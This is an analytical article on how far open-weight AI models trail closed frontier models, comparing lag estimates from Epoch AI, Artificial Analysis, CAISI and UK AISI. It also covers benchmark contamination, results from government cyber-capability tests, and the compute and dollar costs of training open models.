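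The index had also changed, because the researchers recalculate every model's score as new results come in. Moonshot AI's first Kimi K2, from July 2025, had 134.8 points in the October list and 140.6 in the May list, a shift nearly as large as the average gap. Epoch AI has since replaced the bootstrap samples with a Bayesian method, which calculates a range of plausible values for each score directly, so a new estimate might differ slightly even for the same months.

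Epoch AI thinks its estimate of the lag is more likely to be too short than too long, because open models tend to do worse on held-out tests and companies don't always release their best closed models. The lag for specific abilities can also differ from the average. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the lag in hacking at six to seven months.

### The lag on release day and the lag between releases

Raschka uses a different index, the Progress Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It also relies on item response theory and has a scale that stays the same over time. The company's better-known Intelligence Index changes its tests between versions. Raschka measures an open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had matched or exceeded its score to the day its weights were published.

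| Open-weight model | Weights public | Lag on that day | First closed model at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 71 days | GPT-4o |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 days | o1-preview |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 95 days | GPT-5.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 64 days | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 | 175 days | Claude Fable 5 |

Raschka names the closed model only for the last two. The other three are the models whose release dates fit his numbers.

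His article gives two lags for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and both are correct. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, reached Kimi's level on 1 September, and Moonshot AI published Kimi's weights 64 days later, on 4 November. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the best open model was then 93 days behind closed models.

EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Kimi reached the closed model's level "within 93 days", but it took at most 64. The remaining days passed after the weights were already public. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI had launched the model to customers as a service on 23 October. Counting to that date gives 52 days, but Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* still listed the model as proprietary in October.

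An average over all days has to be longer than the lag on release day, for the same reason. Suppose that an open model is L days behind when its weights come out, and that the next better one arrives T days later. The lag then takes the values L, L + 1, L + 2 and so on up to L + T − 1, and its average is

L + (T − 1) / 2

A model's average lag is its lag on release day plus about half the wait for the next better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release, and its lag averaged 78.5 days from 4 November to 3 December. If the next better open model took 100 days to arrive, as long as Moonshot AI took between Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the average would be 113.5 days.

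The wait for a new leading open model can vary a lot. By the scores Epoch AI listed in May 2026, Kimi K2.5 took the open lead from DeepSeek-V3.2 on 27 January, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 took it 70 days later, on 7 April, and Kimi K2.6 took it 13 days after that, on 20 April. A wait of 70 days adds about five weeks to the average lag.

This removes much of the apparent disagreement between the two sources' figures of two and four months. Ergo was not the best open model when Amazon released it, so it doesn't belong in a calculation about the open frontier. The other four models in the table were 90 days behind on average when their weights came out. If a better open model had followed every two months, the average over all days would have been about 120 days, which matches Epoch AI's four months. But four models are too few to prove that the two indexes agree, and the calculation leaves out the difference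 between the generous and the strict rule.

Which number is more useful depends on the purpose. A bank that wants to use the best open model available, whatever the date, is better served by the average over all days. A security team that has just seen a new ability in a closed model needs the time between the closed release and the first open match, because that is how long it has until anyone can download a model with the same ability. For Claude Fable 5.1, this was 64 days at most. When Lambert called the delay a blessing, he had 6 to 18 months in mind. Most of the lags on these general indexes are shorter than that.

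The team also can't know its answer in advance. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, distinguishes between looking backward and looking forward. Looking backward, anyone can find the date when closed models were as good as today's best open model. Looking forward means predicting when open models will equal today's best closed model, and past lags are only a guide to that. On 3 December, no open model had yet reached the level of Claude Fable 5.2.

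People without access to large machines wait longer for frontier performance. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match it within a year.

### Whether the lag is getting shorter

In 2024 TIME reported an estimate from Epoch AI. Ben Cottier, who led the research, said that the best open model equalled closed models "with a lag of about one year". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4.

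The table gives 71 days for the same Meta model because it compares it with a different closed model. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and by the measure used in 2024, it took 16 months for an open model to match it. On the Progress Index, Llama 3.1 405B also matched GPT-4o, which was only 71 days old. Epoch AI's 2025 study treated a small difference in scores as a tie, so it rated Llama 3.1 405B equal to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time. By that measure, the lag was zero until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

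GPT-4 was also unusually hard to catch. It led the ECI for about a year, as The Decoder reports, while later leaders have kept first place for a median of about seven weeks. The lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4. When one model is far ahead, all other developers trail it for a long time, including other closed-model companies. The estimate of about a year describes that period fairly well, but it isn't a reliable measure of the current lag.

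Since then the evidence has been mixed. Two analyses from the summer of 2026 find that open models are catching up faster. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026) measured the lag of the 23 open models that beat every earlier open model on the Intelligence Index. It was 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and 3.4 months for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in June. However, yaroslavvb scored old models on the index's difficult current tests. The earliest part of the series is the least reliable, because the oldest models score so low that their order is partly due to chance.

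In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the analysis firm SemiAnalysis divide the history of language models into three eras, using separate benchmarks for each. They think each era starts when one closed-model company jumps ahead, and that the others then work out how it was done. In the reasoning era, which began with o1-preview in September 2024, open models took 8.5 months to match the first closed model. In the era of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools, they took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers conclude that the time to catch up halves with each era.

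With only three eras, the results depend heavily on where each one starts. Cloutier and colleagues begin the last one with Claude Opus 4.5 because it was the first agent that people found reliable. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did better on the researchers' own tests, and open models took six months to match it. If the era had begun with GPT-5.2, the time to catch up would have fallen by less than a third. The choice of tests matters just as much. On their benchmarks, DeepSeek needed an improved version of R1, from May 2025, to match o1-preview, while on the Progress Index the original R1 matched it in January, 130 days after o1-preview's release.

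*How far behind are open models?* comes to the opposite conclusion, that the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, reaching four to six months on public benchmarks by 2026. For each benchmark, the researchers set a series of score levels, usually five percentage points apart. They then measured the time between the first closed model passing each level and the first open model passing it. This gave them about 110 measurements.

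Their method tends to give longer lags than Raschka's because it also counts the levels below a model's top score. Suppose that closed models passed 40 percent on some test ten months ago and 50 percent three months ago, and that a new model is the first open one to pass both. Raschka would count a lag of three months, while the other method would count both three and ten. The ten-month lag is real, since users of open models had waited that long for one that could score 40 percent. But the first model to pass a level may have been lucky, which favours closed models if more of them took the test, and some of the older scores come from the developers themselves.

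*Prediction*, a forecast published by the AI company Doubleword in June 2026, helps explain why careful people can see opposite trends. On the coding index, open models went from 15 months behind to one or two. On most of the other measures, the lag grew moderately. The average across all 18 measures stayed almost flat, at just under five months. An index weighted heavily towards programming will therefore show open models catching up, while one that gives it little weight may show them falling further behind.

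The same article shows the danger of extending a trend line. Its full title gave 3 December 2026 as the release date of an open model at the frontier, but on that day the best open model was 93 days behind.

The capability gap is no better a guide to the trend, because it jumps with every release. In April 2026 the best open models were 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the Intelligence Index (Artificial Analysis, *Recent open weights model launches*, 2026). In June, yaroslavvb put GLM-5.2 at 51 and the new Claude Fable 5 at 60, a gap of 9. A month later Kimi K3 was within three points of Claude Fable 5, at about a third of the cost per task (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In October Kimi K3.1 Pro passed one of the leading closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Franzen). By 4 December it was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models (EconoTimes).

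The July and December figures behind this apparent reversal aren't directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis had moved from version 4 of its index to version 5, which uses a different set of tests. Closed models had also improved. The best closed model in the May list scored 159 on the ECI. By late October, Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166 and two other models scored higher, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

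The fall in the lag from about a year in 2023 and 2024 to less than half that is well supported, since even the analysis that finds the lag growing again puts it at four to six months on public benchmarks. Analyses disagree about whether the lag has grown or shrunk since January 2025, and Raschka's series doesn't settle the question. Kimi K3.1 Pro had a shorter lag on release than DeepSeek-R1, but only slightly shorter than Llama 3.1 405B had two years earlier. These data give little support to a plan that depends on open models matching closed ones by a particular date or staying half a year behind.

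### Chinese and American open models

Since the second half of 2024, the lag of open models has in practice been the lag of Chinese open models. *How far behind are open models?* repeated its analysis with only Chinese open models and found nearly the same results for the period since July 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B came out. Before then, Chinese models were considerably further behind the frontier than the best open models were.

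American companies continued to release open models. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before GPT-5. It scored 140.8 on the ECI in the list Epoch AI published the following May, nine points below GPT-5. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, a Chinese open model released eleven days before gpt-oss-120b, scored 145.8. By April 2026 the three leading open models on the Intelligence Index were all Chinese: Kimi K2.6, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

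Amazon Ergo was the strongest American open model in December 2026. On 3 December it had 323 points on the Progress Index, 14 fewer than Kimi K3.1 Pro and 45 fewer than Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Fable 5 had reached Ergo's level 177 days earlier. Raschka therefore puts the leading Chinese and American models about three months apart.

He compares the two models' lags on the same day, which matters because Ergo's weights had been public for two days and Kimi's for 29. Comparing their lags on release day, 175 and 64 days, would make the gap between them nearly four months. In early December, a company willing to use Chinese weights could download a model about three months behind the closed frontier. If it ruled them out for legal or political reasons, the best model it could get was about six months behind.

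## Why other tests find a longer lag

In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, put China's best open-weight model about eight months behind the American frontier. Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models around the same time was four months. The two organisations used different tests and also count months differently, which explains much of the difference.

### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

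CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 24 April, on nine benchmarks in five domains. Two were held-out benchmarks, with private questions. In PortBench, which CAISI built, a model must rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles, and CAISI used a set that only a few outside parties may have seen. The other seven benchmarks are public and include difficult hacking exercises (CTF-Archive-Diamond), bugs from real software projects (SWE-Bench Verified), and problems in science and mathematics.

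| Benchmark (percent solved) | Domain | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimated from a subset) |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench (held out) | Software | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
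| ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | no score | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| Overall rating (points) | | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

Judging by DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek was right about some subjects, since V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests. But it was 14 to 17 percentage points behind Opus 4.6 on the hacking exercises, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2.

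CAISI calculates the overall rating with a simpler version of the formula that Epoch AI uses. Each model has an ability θ, and each single task has a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI then converts ability into points, so that 200 more points roughly triple the odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing). GPT-5.5 had 1260 points and V4 Pro had 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are 3^(460/200), or about 12.5, times as high. In a later report, CAISI gives the scale more exactly as ten times the odds for every 400 points, which makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times as high.

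On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. If V4 Pro solves a task 95 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed more than 99 percent of the time, so the same difference in ability almost disappears on an easy test. No benchmark in the table shows a twelvefold difference in odds, and the largest we can calculate is about fivefold, for the hacking exercises. One reason is that a benchmark mixes easy tasks that both models solve with hard ones that neither solves.

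The measured lag also depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. CAISI counted each of the five domains equally, so the three mathematics tests, where all the leading models score over 90 percent, together made up a fifth of the total. If only these nine benchmarks had counted, the three on which V4 Pro did worst would have made up half the rating. But CAISI used 16 benchmarks and 35 models to estimate the lag, so those three probably counted for less.

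The eight-month lag is measured from GPT-5's release in August 2025. Epoch AI would measure from 18 November, when Gemini 3 Pro replaced GPT-5 at the top of its index. By that rule, a model equal to GPT-5 was just over five months behind on the day V4 Pro came out. The two organisations mostly agree about the models' ability. Epoch AI's list put Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4 Pro, slightly above GPT-5.

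CAISI and Raschka measure how long ago a customer could first have bought the same ability, while Epoch AI measures how long ago that ability was still the best on sale. CAISI also drew trend lines through each country's successive leading models and found them roughly eight months apart, so its figure doesn't depend on GPT-5 alone.

### Objections to CAISI's result

CAISI has a reason to find a long lag, because it belongs to the Department of Commerce, whose leadership would like American models to win. In September 2025 CAISI announced its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models with a statement by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that "American AI dominates". He called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

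CAISI's later findings have suited him less. In May it found V4 Pro cheaper to use than a comparable American model on most tests. Two months later its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that Chinese open-weight model, released on 16 June, about level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old. Cloutier and colleagues, who work for a private firm and used different benchmarks, also found that GLM-5.2 was the open model that caught up with GPT-5.2.

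CAISI checked that it was running V4 Pro properly by reproducing the score DeepSeek had reported on GPQA-Diamond, so a badly configured model is unlikely to explain the longer lag. But outsiders can't inspect the questions in PortBench, so they can't tell whether some are faulty or happen to suit one company's models.

A held-out benchmark may also be less private for closed models. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers, but it had to send its questions to the OpenAI and Anthropic models through a cloud service. A company that kept such questions could train its next model on them, which would make open models look further behind than they are. Nobody has shown that any company did this with CAISI's tests.

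Critics can also object to the choice of benchmarks. CAISI says it committed to its set in advance, which answers the suspicion that it ran many tests and published the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. But the set could still have favoured American models from the start, for example by giving a fifth of the weight to one collection of visual puzzles.

CAISI also changes its set of tests from one report to the next. In July it dropped ARC-AGI-2 from its table of results and added a hacking test called ExploitBench. V4 Pro had done badly on ARC-AGI-2, so the drop in the lag from eight months to six may partly reflect the change of tests. GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent on PortBench, no better than V4 Pro. That was well below even Claude Opus 4.6, though Z.ai had described its model as between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding.

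### Whether developers train for public tests

Like CAISI's, other private benchmarks show a longer lag than public ones. The analysis of 17 benchmarks that found the lag growing since DeepSeek-R1 covered nine public and eight private benchmarks. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. The private group included FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and a test by the research group METR of how long a task a model can complete. The lag changed similarly over time in both groups, which suggests that public benchmarks still show the trend even if they understate the size of the lag.

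The researchers suspected that developers of open models fail to remove all the test questions from their training text, or that they train for the tests. According to Cloutier and colleagues, a developer can train for a public benchmark without using its actual questions, by creating many reinforcement-learning tasks that closely resemble it. The model then improves at the benchmark much faster than at the work the benchmark is supposed to represent.

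If this explained V4 Pro's results, an American model with the same public scores should do better than V4 Pro on private tests. CAISI made such a comparison while comparing costs. It looked for American models that did about as well as V4 Pro on public benchmarks and weren't much more expensive per token. Only GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model, qualified. On PortBench, GPT-5.4 mini scored 41 percent and V4 Pro scored 44 percent. They tied on the hacking exercises.

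V4 Pro's public scores therefore seem to exaggerate its ability no more than a small OpenAI model's do. This is only one comparison, and OpenAI may train its small models for public benchmarks too. Technical problems left GPT-5.4 mini without a score on ARC-AGI-2, the other held-out test. Still, the comparison counts against the idea that V4 Pro's weakness on PortBench comes from a habit found only among Chinese or open-model developers.

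The kind of task probably matters more in CAISI's results. In December 2025 CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier open model from Moonshot AI. It scored 89.3 percent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of exam questions, and GPT-5 scored 89.8. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, it scored 40.0 percent and GPT-5 scored 73.5. Both benchmarks are public, so secrecy can't explain why the gap was so much larger on Cybench. Hacking exercises require many steps, and a model has to notice its mistakes as it works. V4 Pro's low score on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is also public, fits this pattern.

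The two explanations are hard to separate in the 17-benchmark analysis, because all three of its reasoning benchmarks were private. A long lag on them could arise because the tests were private or because they required reasoning.

Testing faults may make the lag look longer on private benchmarks. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store the data. Some hosts run the models slightly wrong, which lowers their scores in ways that are hard to detect. CAISI avoided this by using its own servers. Closed-model companies have also had some exposure to test material. OpenAI had access to some FrontierMath material, and the ARC puzzles passed through the closed-model companies' services. If this exposure raised closed models' scores, it also made the lag look longer.

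A private benchmark can also show hardly any lag. In AA-Briefcase, from Artificial Analysis, models produce spreadsheets, presentations and other office work from thousands of private input files. In July 2026 Kimi K3 scored 1543 points, behind only Claude Fable 5 with 1574 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 1501. If the ratings follow the usual Elo formula from chess, Fable 5 would win about 54 percent of direct comparisons with K3. Moonshot AI published K3's weights seven weeks after Fable 5 came out. K3 was weaker on presentation and took nearly an hour per task. Because the input files are private, training on leaked questions can't easily account for its result.

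K3 also did well in public comparisons. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's test of front-end coding, which is programming the part of a website or app that users see. American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind. K3's result showed that an estimate of the average lag is a poor guide to what the next model will be able to do in a particular kind of work.

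#### Why old benchmarks make the lag look short

Cloutier and colleagues think it is a mistake to use one set of benchmarks for all models, because people design each benchmark to tell apart the models of their day. Developers then improve their models until most scores are close to the maximum, and people lose interest in the benchmark. School mathematics problems were useful in 2023. After o1-preview came out in 2024, testers needed competition mathematics and very obscure expert questions, and since then they have moved on to long tasks in which a model writes software or searches the web.

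This helps explain CAISI's table. V4 Pro was within three points of GPT-5.5 on the three mathematics contests, which test the skills that reasoning models developed first. It was 34 points behind on PortBench and 39 behind on the hacking exercises, both of which test agents. An index with many older tests will therefore show a shorter lag than one that concentrates on the newest skills of the leading companies' models.

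The drawback is that someone has to choose which tests represent the current era. Cloutier and colleagues say they chose theirs by "personal taste and popularity". Kimi K3 did better than Fable 5 on their combined score, yet they still preferred Fable for their own daily work. They attribute this partly to the software Anthropic has built around the model and partly to the limits of benchmarks, so up-to-date public tests evidently don't always measure everything that matters to users.

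### The lag in hacking and in visual tasks

Two governments have tested AI models' hacking skills, with fairly similar results. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports a study by AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute. AISI used 70 tests of specific hacking skills. GLM-5.2 performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out 4.3 months earlier, and V4 Pro fell between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Overall, AISI estimated that open models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. They were a little further behind on long simulated attacks.

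CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in hacking ability. By its measurements, GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall. The agreement between the two agencies is somewhat reassuring for anyone who distrusts CAISI's motives, though the agencies work together and so aren't entirely independent.

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 a few days before Moonshot AI published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it clearly better than GLM-5.2 but well below the best closed models. In ExploitBench, a model must build an attack from a known flaw in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The most capable closed models achieved this in 20 of 41 cases on average, and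 K3 in none.

The agencies also had the models attack a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the strongest American models reached between steps 28 and 29. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while two closed models completed it in six and seven of ten.

The agencies didn't express K3's lag in months. They estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, so the estimate is less certain than for other models. They also switched off the outer safeguards of the American models, such as the filters that block dangerous requests. That is the right way to compare the models' abilities, but the public can't use the closed models without these safeguards, so the difference in what customers can get the models to do may be smaller.

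The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was so far behind in hacking. If a closed model refuses to write attacks, another developer can't learn that skill from its answers. This is plausible, but GLM-5.2 lagged less in hacking than in general ability, which is a reason to doubt it.

Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that by October Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 had the highest score of any open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Closed models had reached that level six to seven months earlier. That lag is longer than AISI's figure for GLM-5.2, but the two figures come from different tests, so they don't prove that open models fell further behind over the summer.

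Visual reasoning is another weak point. In September Epoch AI published a test with 60 photographs of deliberately misassembled IKEA furniture. The model has to compare each photograph with the assembly instructions and find the mistake. GPT-6 Astra got 80 percent right, nearly three times the score of the best model of November 2025. Kimi K3 was about seven months behind the frontier, according to DoNews' *GPT-6 Astra在宜家家具组装测试中达80%准确率*, a short news item written by an AI model. K3 was 95 days behind on the Progress Index and nearly level with Fable 5 at office work, so a company that wants an open model for repair or installation can't rely on the model's general ranking.

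### Models that companies have not released

All these tests compare only models that the testers could access. Companies may hold back stronger ones for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, according to Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*. Raschka says companies may have reached the scores in his data earlier with private models.

OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic waited 114 days between training Claude Mythos and releasing Claude Fable 5, which they treat as the public version. Their estimate assumes that training ended in mid-February 2026. They use the longer delay for GPT-4 to answer people who say that open models seem to catch up faster only because closed-model companies now spend longer on safety tests.

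Open-model developers also take time to test and prepare a finished model. The lag between the dates on which the two sides had the same ability is therefore

lag in development = lag in release + closed company's delay − open company's delay

Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1. If Anthropic had finished its model 114 days before releasing it, and Moonshot AI had finished its own 30 days before release, the lag in development would have been 64 + 114 − 30 = 148 days. Both delays are made up for this example, since outsiders rarely know the real ones. If the two delays had been equal, the lag in development would also have been 64 days.

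CAISI's July report shows how strong a restricted model can be. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations, scored 57 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 41 percent for GPT-5.5, 38 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 21 percent for GLM-5.2. Mythos Preview hardly mattered to businesses choosing a model, because they couldn't buy it, but it matters a great deal to a government that wants to know how far ahead American companies are, because those companies can use such models in their own research before anyone else can.

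### How long today's closed models will stay ahead

A backward-looking lag is the time since a closed model first reached the level of today's best open model, and a forward-looking lag is the time until an open model matches today's best closed one. DeepSeek-R1, for example, matched o1-preview on several benchmarks 4.3 months after o1-preview came out. That is the backward-looking lag for January 2025, when R1 came out, and the forward-looking lag for September 2024, when o1-preview did.

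People who plan ahead usually want the forward-looking lag, but nobody can measure it for recent models. Averaging only the cases in which an open model has already caught up gives too short a lag, because the slowest cases are still unfinished. For example, if an open model has already caught up with a closed model released in the past six months, it must have done so in less than six months. The 17-benchmark analysis reports backward-looking lags to avoid this bias.

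The two are related in a simple way. The forward-looking lag today will equal the backward-looking lag on the day an open model catches up. If the lag stays constant, they are the same. Suppose instead that it is 8 months now and grows by 3 months a year, or a quarter of a month each month. If the wait is F months, then

F = 8 + F/4

so F is about 10.7 months. If the lag shrank at the same rate, the wait would be 6.4 months. The disagreement about whether open models are catching up therefore makes a difference of more than four months in this example, even if everyone accepts the figure of eight for today.

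In its July report, CAISI draws straight trend lines through the leading models since o1 and shades the range where such a line could plausibly lie. Extending the lines gives a rough estimate of when Chinese models will reach a given level, but the shading covers only uncertainty about a steady trend. A closed-model company that found a new method, as OpenAI did with o1-preview, could suddenly lengthen the wait, and an open developer that learned the method quickly could shorten it again.

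## What it costs to train and run an open model

Open models can stay a few months behind the frontier only if their developers can afford to keep following it. People who argue about "the cost of a model" may mean any of four things:

1. the final training run, which produces the published weights
2. research, including small experiments beforehand and runs that failed
3. the chips and data centres on which the work takes place
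4. running the finished model for its users.

A business that downloads an open model pays only to run it, while the developer pays for everything. The cost of renting chips overlaps with the cost of owning and running them, because the hourly rent already includes part of what the owner spent on the chip, the building and the electricity.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

The most widely quoted figure is $5.576 million for DeepSeek-V3, the model of December 2024 on which DeepSeek built R1. It comes from DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The company used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour is a GPU-hour), so 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million. Training the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. DeepSeek then assumed that an H800 rents for $2 an hour:

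2.788 million GPU-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

The GPU-hours are believable. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) calculated 2.9 × 10²⁴ with its own formulas and predicted 2.5 million GPU-hours. But it priced them at only $2.9 million because it assumed a much lower hourly rent, so the dollar figure depends heavily on the rent assumed.

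It also covers only the final run. DeepSeek says it excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, methods and data. It leaves out salaries and the purchase of the chips too. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At an illustrative $30,000 each, the 2,048 chips in DeepSeek's cluster would cost $61 million, eleven times the famous figure. The 5,000 GPU-hours listed for post-training look low because V3 learned some of its reasoning from a model in the R1 series. They amount to less than two and a half hours on the cluster, which can hardly have covered training that model too.

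The Allen Institute's researchers think a single dollar figure gives a poor picture of what training takes, so *Olmo 3* (2025) reports elapsed time instead. Their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took 56 days from the start of training to evaluation on a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. This figure includes idle hours, which DeepSeek's appears to leave out. In one stage of post-training, a full set of trial runs needed about 18 hours but took several days because the cluster was unstable. The researchers also had to repeat reinforcement-learning experiments to find good settings. The 56 days still mostly cover applying an existing recipe and exclude most of the work of developing it.

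Final training runs can be cheap outside China too. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists 2.1 million H100-hours for OpenAI's gpt-oss, or $4.2 million at $2 an hour. It also lists the $0.53 million that the Chinese company MiniMax reported for its M1 model. That figure is easy to mistake for the full training cost, but it covers only three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 chips and excludes what MiniMax had already spent to train the underlying model.

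### What developers have disclosed since

DeepSeek's figure is two years old, and today's leading models are much larger. For most of them, outsiders have to estimate the cost of the final training run from what the developers publish.

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives enough detail for a rough estimate of the pre-training cost, though its abstract, unlike the V3 report's, doesn't state GPU-hours. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion for each token, and trained on 33 trillion tokens. Its pre-training therefore took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, three times as many as V3's. If DeepSeek got as much computation from each GPU-hour as it did with V3 and paid the same $2 an hour, the run would have taken 7.9 million GPU-hours and cost about $16 million. This estimate excludes post-training, in which DeepSeek trained separate expert models for subjects such as mathematics and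 programming, then trained one model to combine their skills.

Moonshot AI has published less about Kimi K3. The Chinese technology outlet 腾讯科技 (2026), in *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, reports that the company hasn't disclosed the number or type of chips, the number of training tokens or the GPU-hours. K3 uses about 104 billion parameters for each token. If it trained on 30 trillion tokens, which is only a guess based on Moonshot AI's previous model, pre-training would have taken 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations and cost about $30 million at V3's rates. With 50 trillion tokens, it would have cost over $50 million.

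Moonshot AI revealed some information about the cost of training agents. A model that is learning to use a computer needs one to practise on, so the company creates a sandbox, an isolated temporary machine, for each attempt. *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”* (许, 2026) reports that the company created 51,219,741 sandboxes while training and testing K3. A sandbox can spend up to 98 percent of its time waiting for the model's next instruction, so Moonshot AI wrote software that freezes a waiting sandbox, frees its memory and processor, and can resume it in as little as 49 milliseconds. The formula for pre-training compute does not include the cost of running these sandboxes.

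Epoch AI's list from May has no compute estimate for Z.ai's GLM-5, which was released in February 2026. The nearest figure is 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations for its predecessor, GLM-4.7.

These sums are far smaller than what the leading American companies spend. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure from July to September 2026. At that rate, it would spend the $5.6 million for V3 in about 75 minutes. These figures are little help in judging which company trains models more efficiently, because the V3 figure covers one successful training run, while Anthropic's covers the whole company's research, failed experiments and service to customers.

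### An eleventh of GPT-5's training compute

Comparing training operations is fairer than comparing dollars, because it doesn't require assuming a rental price for the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, about eleven times as many. The two models have similar scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), although K2.5 came out nearly six months later.

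| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's confidence | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 146.5 |
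| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 144.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 148.2 |

Anyone can check Epoch AI's Kimi estimate against published figures. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, and *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports training the same model on about 15 trillion more. At roughly 6 operations per active parameter per token, the total is 5.9 × 10²⁴ operations, almost exactly Epoch AI's figure. The main uncertainty is how much compute reinforcement learning added.

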